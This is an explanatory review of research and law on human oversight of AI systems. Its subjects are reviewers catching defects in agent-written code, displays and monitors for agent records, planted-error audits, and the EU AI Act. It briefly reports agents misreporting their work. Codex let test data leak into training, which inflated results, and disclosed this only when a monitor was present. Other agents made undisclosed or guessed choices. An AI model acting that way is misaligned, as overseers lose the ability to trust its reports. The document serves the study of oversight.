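- In 23, the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In five, the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
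- In five, a test exposed the defect but the participant didn't realise it.
- In four, the participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

In about four-fifths of the failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the problem, though a manager who counted the tests they ran or the questions they asked would have thought them diligent.

Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If programmers lose skill by delegating to agents, as some doctors may have done by using colonoscopy software, their reviews would probably get worse.

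The rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier code had done. They checked about as often as before but were better at recognising what their tests showed. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement. One participant began to think there "might be a trap in the questions". A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than they would in most jobs. But like Anthropic's testers, they had no code of their own at stake.

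### How to display what the agent did

Reviewers can test code by running it, but an agent that researches a question on the web leaves them an answer and a long record of its steps to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of displaying that record in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser.

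The standard display listed every step, with summaries and screenshots. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

The team then tried three shorter displays on tasks the agent had already finished:

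| Display | Right judgement when the answer was wrong | Right judgement when the answer was correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements, plus the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it can show a sensible sequence of steps while hiding an error in one of them.

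For the last study, the team added the checklist and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the standard one, a difference that could easily be chance. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that they rejected two correct answers with the standard display and none with the new one.

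People who caught an error took 230 seconds with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one, though this difference could be due to chance. The new display did not help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

The green ticks may be partly to blame, because the checklist showed a tick even when the agent's record wrongly said that it had met a requirement. In the fact-checking research, raters also did better with the evidence alone than with both the evidence and the AI's verdict. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the checklists by hand, and software that generated them might add errors.

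### Selecting the decisions to verify

Software could also pick out the few decisions that most need a person's judgement. For example, an agent analysing data might drop incomplete records. That may be reasonable, but it changes which people the conclusion applies to, and the user may never find out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such decisions.

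An ordinary program divides the agent's record into pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph of a reply or a command with its result, and groups them by what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent reported. A language model then reads the groups and looks for a choice that matters to the task and that the user has not approved. It states the choice, its effect and what the user should decide, and cites one or two pieces of evidence. The model marks a decision as one the user must hear about if, for instance, it breaks an explicit instruction, risks substantial rework or would probably change what the user wants. The program only organises the evidence, so the quality of the selection depends on the model's judgement.

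The team's benchmark, AgentMonBench, measures that judgement in three sets of 100 software cases:

- **SpecGAP:** The researchers deleted requirements from a project's documentation. The model has to find the behaviour in the code that the documentation no longer covers.
- **SilentSwap:** They made five changes to a project's code that contradict its documentation but pass its existing tests. The model has to find all five.
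- **FeedbackTrace:** They cut off records of real coding sessions just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The model has to identify the decision behind the objection.

Organising the evidence helped most of the eight models, but they still missed a lot. On FeedbackTrace, the best models cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 61% of sessions. On SilentSwap, organising the evidence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changes from 0.43 to 0.57 out of 1, but its score for understanding them stayed at 0.60.

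The instructions for SilentSwap and FeedbackTrace told the model that there was something to find. In ordinary use it would also have to judge whether there was anything to find, which is harder, and the scores don't measure how often it would raise false alarms. FeedbackTrace also includes only decisions that users objected to, so it leaves out the ones nobody noticed, where a monitor could help most.

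Sun and colleagues did not test whether people catch more errors with this help. Human reviewers checked the benchmark's answer key. The paper also describes five demonstrations with OpenAI's Codex. In one, Codex had let test data leak into a model's training, which made the results look better than they were. Codex disclosed this only when it had the monitor. An experiment like the display studies would be needed to show whether users act correctly on such warnings and whether they stop checking what the monitor leaves out.

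### Whether review has become the bottleneck

The most detailed evidence comes from a software company that set out to double its output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

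The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with a human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, while the number without one roughly quadrupled, from 61 to about 245.

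Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps the skipped reviews would have caught few serious defects, or automated reviewers caught them instead. Any damage may also take longer to appear, since these measures miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. The study covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets, and the changes in review practices were not randomly assigned.

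The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. Reviewers find fewer defects in large changes, according to research summarised in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). More AI-written code can therefore reduce the share of defects caught in the reviews that still take place.

A much larger study gives less direct evidence. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. After adopting agents that work alongside them, developers produced 741% more lines of code, but only 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. The economists attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, including review. That is plausible, but the pattern would look much the same if many of the extra lines were not worth releasing.

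In every month covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' pull requests to public GitHub projects took less time to merge (become part of the project) than people's did, but projects also reviewed them less often. In the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 58% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Much of the speed therefore seems to come from skipping review.

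Review has evidently become a constraint in at least some organisations, which have responded partly by reviewing less. All of this evidence is observational. The randomised trials that He and colleagues cite measured how fast developers finish tasks with AI, not the effects of review. A company could learn how useful its reviews are by randomly exempting some low-risk changes from human review and counting the defects that surface over the following year.

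### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A company can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch, which a count of reviewed changes doesn't show. Researchers did this with mammograms in a working screening service. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for AI agents at banks. The system would occasionally show a reviewer a harmless but incorrect action, record the response and block the action before it took effect. If the records showed that reviewers approved almost everything by reflex, the bank could no longer describe the agent as working under human approval. The paper gives no results for this proposal.

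In the SilentSwap method, an engineer plants a defect in finished code by changing one documented behaviour, confirms that the existing tests still pass, and writes a new test that fails only on the altered version. The new test proves that the defect is real and could also keep it out of the product if the reviewer missed it.

The main cost is the number of errors needed. To estimate a catch rate to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a company needs:

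n ≈ 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

Suppose an organization plants 96 defects to measure how many its reviewers catch, and those reviewers handle 1,000 changes a month. If it plants a defect in 1% of the changes, the measurement takes almost ten months. If it plants one in 10%, the measurement takes one month, but defects become much more common than usual. People tend to find more of what they see often, so the measured rate would be too high. If each planted defect takes 45 minutes to prepare and 15 minutes to review, all 96 take 96 hours of work. Measuring ten reviewers separately would require ten times as many defects.

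The catch rate also depends on which errors the company plants. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a company would have recorded a rate of 75% if it had planted only errors like the ignored refund, but 8% if it had planted only errors like the back-to-back classes. Companies should therefore plant errors similar to those that have caused trouble before, and record a separate catch rate for each kind.

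Reviewers who know about the programme may look more carefully, which is useful but may not last. Participants in the same study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

### When review at the end is too late

Hsu and colleagues grade agents' actions by how easily someone can reverse them. Some of their examples are:

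| Action | Reversible? |
|---|---|
| Draft an email or report | Fully |
| Open a pull request | Yes |
| Merge code | Partly |
| Make a trade that can still be cancelled | Partly |
| Notify a customer or publish something | Hard to reverse |
| Release a payment or file a report with a regulator | No |
| Change access permissions or deploy software to customers | No, and it can increase other risks |

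Suppose 1% of an agent's payments are wrong, each mistake costs $10,000, and a reviewer catches 60% of them. A review before payment prevents an expected loss of $60 per payment. If the bank can recover only one mistaken payment in five, the same review after payment recovers an expected $12. A review that costs $20 is therefore worthwhile only before payment. For a trade with a cancellation period, the deadline for the review is the end of that period.

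The agent can still do most of the work without interruption if it stops before the irreversible step. It can write the emails or prepare the payments, and a person can review them all at once before anything goes out. Magentic-UI asks for approval before irreversible actions. The experiment with the auditor's invoices showed that the reviewer also needs to see the work that led to the final step.

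A person can also review the plan before the agent starts, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans. But this review can't catch mistakes the agent makes later. In the aquarium task, a reviewer could have approved a good plan to look up the ticket prices, and the agent would still have guessed the one price it couldn't find.

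## Human oversight required by law in public decisions

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee software that helps public authorities decide who receives a benefit, who waits for trial in jail or which families social workers investigate. Public authorities therefore often have less freedom than software companies to drop a review that catches too few errors. The laws and policies tend to describe the overseer's powers without setting a standard for how well the overseer uses them.

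### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some of these are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are used for purposes listed in an annex, including hiring, decisions about public benefits and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces).

According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to supply it in a form that enables overseers to:

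- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to take, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An agency that gave its staff no authority to overrule the system would therefore break this duty, even if the provider had met its own.

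A stricter rule for remote biometric identification bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 16% of false matches get past both. The second person adds less if both find the same false matches convincing. The rule also leads to more true matches being rejected, since two people who each wrongly reject 5% of them would together reject almost 10%. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

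Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it that summer, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Under the amended *Article 113*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in the annex and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

### What the article leaves open

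Article 14 does not set the share of errors an overseer must catch or limit how many correct outputs an overseer may overturn. It also does not specify how long overseers should have for each case or how to test them.

Suppose a benefits agency's software decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong. One overseer catches 20 of the errors and another catches 160. Both may understand the system, know about automation bias and have the power to override a decision. A regulator could still conclude that the first overseer's work is not effective, but the article contains no figure to support that conclusion.

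A single required catch rate would not suit every system, because the rate that makes a check worthwhile depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do, and the Act covers everything from medical devices to job applications. But lawmakers could have required deployers to measure their overseers' catch rate without setting a target. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If those logs record overrides, an agency could count them, but it would still need planted errors or a second review of some cases to find out what its overseers had missed.

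Technical standards may eventually fill some of the gap. The law presumes that a system complies if it follows the relevant European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The delay was one reason for postponing the duty.

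### Green's argument

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 documents, including 23 proposed or existing laws, for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). He found three approaches to oversight. Some documents restrict decisions that software makes entirely by itself. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the software. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the overseer can overrule the software, understands it and weighs all the relevant information.

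Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone sign them off. Human discretion often makes decisions worse. Judges in several parts of the United States increased detention by overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London believed three times as many matches from a facial recognition system as were correct. Article 14 may exempt this kind of use from the two-person rule.

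Green also finds little support for the requirements for meaningful oversight, which resemble the list in Article 14. Explanations of an algorithm's output can lead people to trust it even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to verify the output, so making them aware of it, as Article 14 calls for, may not change much.

Green's second claim is that ineffective oversight does harm of its own. Officials who worry that a tool is inaccurate or unfair add a human check. Because the check seems to address their concern, the agency adopts a tool it might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, people blame the worker who approved the decision instead of the managers who chose the system.

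Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no point in using a score that may only support sentences judges would have chosen anyway. To improve sentences, the score has to change some of them, and then judges need to know when to trust it.

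Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs frequent overrides to be acceptable.

The evidence about how people use algorithms is strong enough to reject the assumption that a human check will work by default, but it does not show that such checks always fail. In Vaccaro and colleagues' later review, when people were better at the task than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done otherwise. Some might have rejected a flawed tool, while others might have used it with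 no human check.

### Reasons for a human decision besides accuracy

Human oversight can serve purposes other than reducing errors. In 2025, specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law discussed it at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed accountability, human autonomy and risk reduction among the possible aims of oversight.

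Accountability requires someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. But blaming an overseer is fair only if they had a real chance to prevent the error. At the seminar, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argued that an effective overseer needs enough control over the system, enough information about the situation and suitable intentions. Without that control and information, the overseer may become what Elish (2019) called a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) raises the same concern. The operator in the Tempe crash came close to this, since Uber had removed most of the other safeguards. Accountability is therefore a reason to give overseers real power, but it doesn't justify adding nominal overseers.

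The right to be heard is a stronger reason. Someone who contests a decision may have evidence that is in no database, such as proof that they missed an appointment because they were in the hospital. An official who hears this has more information than the software did, so the low rate at which people catch errors in routine output doesn't show that appeals are useless. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain, and that a remedy can take a long time. This supports preventing errors as well as hearing appeals. Article 14 doesn't provide a hearing. Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that it covers oversight while a system is in use, and that reviewing a contested decision is a separate kind of human involvement.

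People may also be needed for cases that a system was not built to handle. Green accepts that algorithms can't adapt to new or unusual circumstances, and that individual justice sometimes requires human judgement. But people may not successfully combine their own knowledge with the algorithm's advice, because they tend to give too much weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. Child-protection agencies have tested whether people can combine the two.

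### Child-protection screening

In the United States, child-protection agencies receive reports about roughly a tenth of all children each year and can't visit every family. Staff have to decide within minutes which reports to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they use a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Green acknowledges this finding but also cites a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. Overrides help overall only if staff also accept most of the correct scores. Whether children come to less harm is a better test than how many errors staff override.

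Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran such a test in one of Colorado's largest counties, where three or four teams of about five social workers met each weekday to review the latest reports. The researchers randomly assigned households to determine whether the team had access to a risk score, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The trial included 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

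The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. The chance of removal was below 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Developers had trained the model on about 500,000 earlier cases. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. They then discussed the case until they all agreed on what to do.

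Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of reports in both groups. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into one index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

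The evidence that harm fell is promising but not conclusive. The result for the index only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had registered its six parts in advance but not the method of combining them. Several of the separate measures became significant only when the researchers limited the analysis to children referred in the first year, which they had not planned to do. Hospital visits are also an indirect measure of abuse, because many abused children never go to hospital and many injured children have not been abused. A similar trial in another agency lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children, because the pandemic disrupted it and it used a different method of randomisation.

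The trial also does not settle whether the score makes decisions fairer. Estimated differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large with the score, but chance could explain the change. Teams with the score investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable increase in harm, but only about 4% of the children were Black.

The trial compared workers who had the score with workers who didn't, so it measured what the algorithm added to human decisions. Measuring what the human check added to the algorithm would have required a group in which the score alone decided, which was neither legal nor practical. The researchers instead estimated this effect statistically and concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone would have done. This comparison is more relevant to judging an oversight rule, but the evidence for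 it is weaker than the evidence from the randomised comparison.

### What the workers knew that the score left out

The algorithm could not take into account why someone had just called, because the agency did not upload the text of new allegations to the state's servers. The algorithm relied mainly on the household's earlier contact with child protection, and 29% of the children had no such history in their family. The team heard the full account of the call before looking at the score.

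The two kinds of information could conflict. A child with no history would tend to get a low score even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate. A long family history would tend to produce a high score even if the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Managers had used examples like these to train workers not to rely on the score alone.

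Workers could look up nearly everything the algorithm used. In Amin and colleagues' theory, such overlap can make advice harmful, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. The teams' notes suggest that the score freed them from searching old records and drew their attention to family structure and recent changes. The benefits came mostly in complex reports, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

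Workers also had a different aim from the algorithm, which predicted whether a child would be removed from home. They had to judge whether an investigation would help. A high-risk family may already be receiving all the support an investigation could offer. This may be why children did better when teams had the score, even though those teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children.

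These results count against Green's claim that people can't reliably combine an algorithm's advice with other considerations. But the workers had unusually good conditions. They knew what went into the score, had important additional information, and decided in groups. A benefits officer who sees only a recommendation and the data behind it lacks these advantages. The trial is also the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt an algorithm.

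### Three kinds of human involvement

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override a system and stop it, but these powers are very different. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of involvement by how much a person can influence the result, with a route planner as the example. The last column shows one way each could go wrong.

| Kind | The person's part | With a route planner | Possible failure |
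|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Accept the result or stop the system | Take the suggested route or ignore it | The driver knows that one road is closed but can't correct the route |
| Endpoint action | Complete the decision after the system has done its work | Choose the fastest, cheapest or most reliable route | The best route is not among the options |
| Involved interaction | Answer questions throughout, with each answer affecting later steps | Ask to visit a relative, then discuss when and how to travel | An early mistake leads every later step astray |

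The definitions come from the theory of computation. Let x be the case and f the person's way of answering questions. Under trivial monitoring, the system produces g(x), a result that doesn't depend on f, and the person can only prevent it from taking effect. In an endpoint action, the system prepares a single question, q(x), and the person's answer, f(q(x)), is the final result. In an involved interaction, the system uses the person's first answer, a₁ = f(q₁(x)), to form the next question, so that a₂ = f(q₂(x, a₁)), and can repeat this step as often as necessary.

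A stop button alone provides only trivial monitoring. That may be enough for a machine that is about to injure someone, but stopping a benefits system leaves the claimant without a decision. The power to replace the system's output allows an endpoint action, taken after the system has produced its result. Article 14 does not require a system to seek human input earlier, when a person might still correct a false assumption.

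Chiodo and colleagues think that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because people have more opportunities to notice problems and contribute their own judgement. But the result is harder to predict because it depends on many human answers, and responsibility can become unclear. If a caseworker answers ten questions and the system reaches a harmful decision, the cause may be one of the answers, the choice of questions or the way the system combined them. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to take account of how much influence a person actually had when assigning blame.

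Their mathematics treats the person as a fixed function, whose answers don't depend on how many questions came before. But people tire, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so asking more questions could make each answer less reliable. The typology also leaves out what the person knows. The Colorado teams had heard the call, but their decisions count as endpoint actions, just as those of a clerk who saw only the score would.

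### What researchers can't yet measure

The Dagstuhl participants defined oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risks sufficiently. They noted that any threshold for "sufficient" requires a value judgement. Even if an experiment showed that overseers catch 70% of wrongful benefit refusals, society would still have to decide whether to accept the other 30%.

Langer and colleagues list possible indicators for the parts of oversight that researchers can measure, including how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs, how long they take to resolve a problem, how heavy their mental workload is, and how the system performs with and without them. The participants had not agreed on which of these would show that oversight is effective. They called for long-term studies and for ways to quantify human effort and risks that affect whole systems, and they planned a software toolkit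 to make oversight testable.

Some harms are hard to detect one case at a time. Suppose hiring software recommends 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. A recruiter who reviews individual applications may find nothing wrong with any recommendation, because the difference appears only in the totals. The seminar's working group on hiring therefore distinguished between reviewing individual matches and monitoring the algorithm's overall performance. An organisation could catch most of the errors in individual matches and still miss discrimination.

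### Current advice on AI agents

Rules written for single decisions are hard to apply to an agent that takes hundreds of actions. The Dagstuhl group was unsure whether the AI Act permits highly autonomous systems in high-risk areas. International advice published in July 2026 recommends human decisions at selected points, because people can't approve every action an agent takes. Those points depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Singapore's governance framework lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

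Developers have begun to build such distinctions into their products. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask for confirmation before actions with real consequences, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to refuse some high-risk tasks. Amazon's tools for building agents let a person approve an action or change its details. Changing the details gives the person more influence than a yes-or-no choice, and could help when the agent proposes the right action with the wrong amount or recipient.

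The 2026 advice also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but it doesn't specify a maximum error rate for the agent, how many actions to check, or what share of errors the people checking them must catch. An organisation has to set these thresholds itself, and it can't rely on users' approval rates, which may be high only because people have stopped reading the requests.
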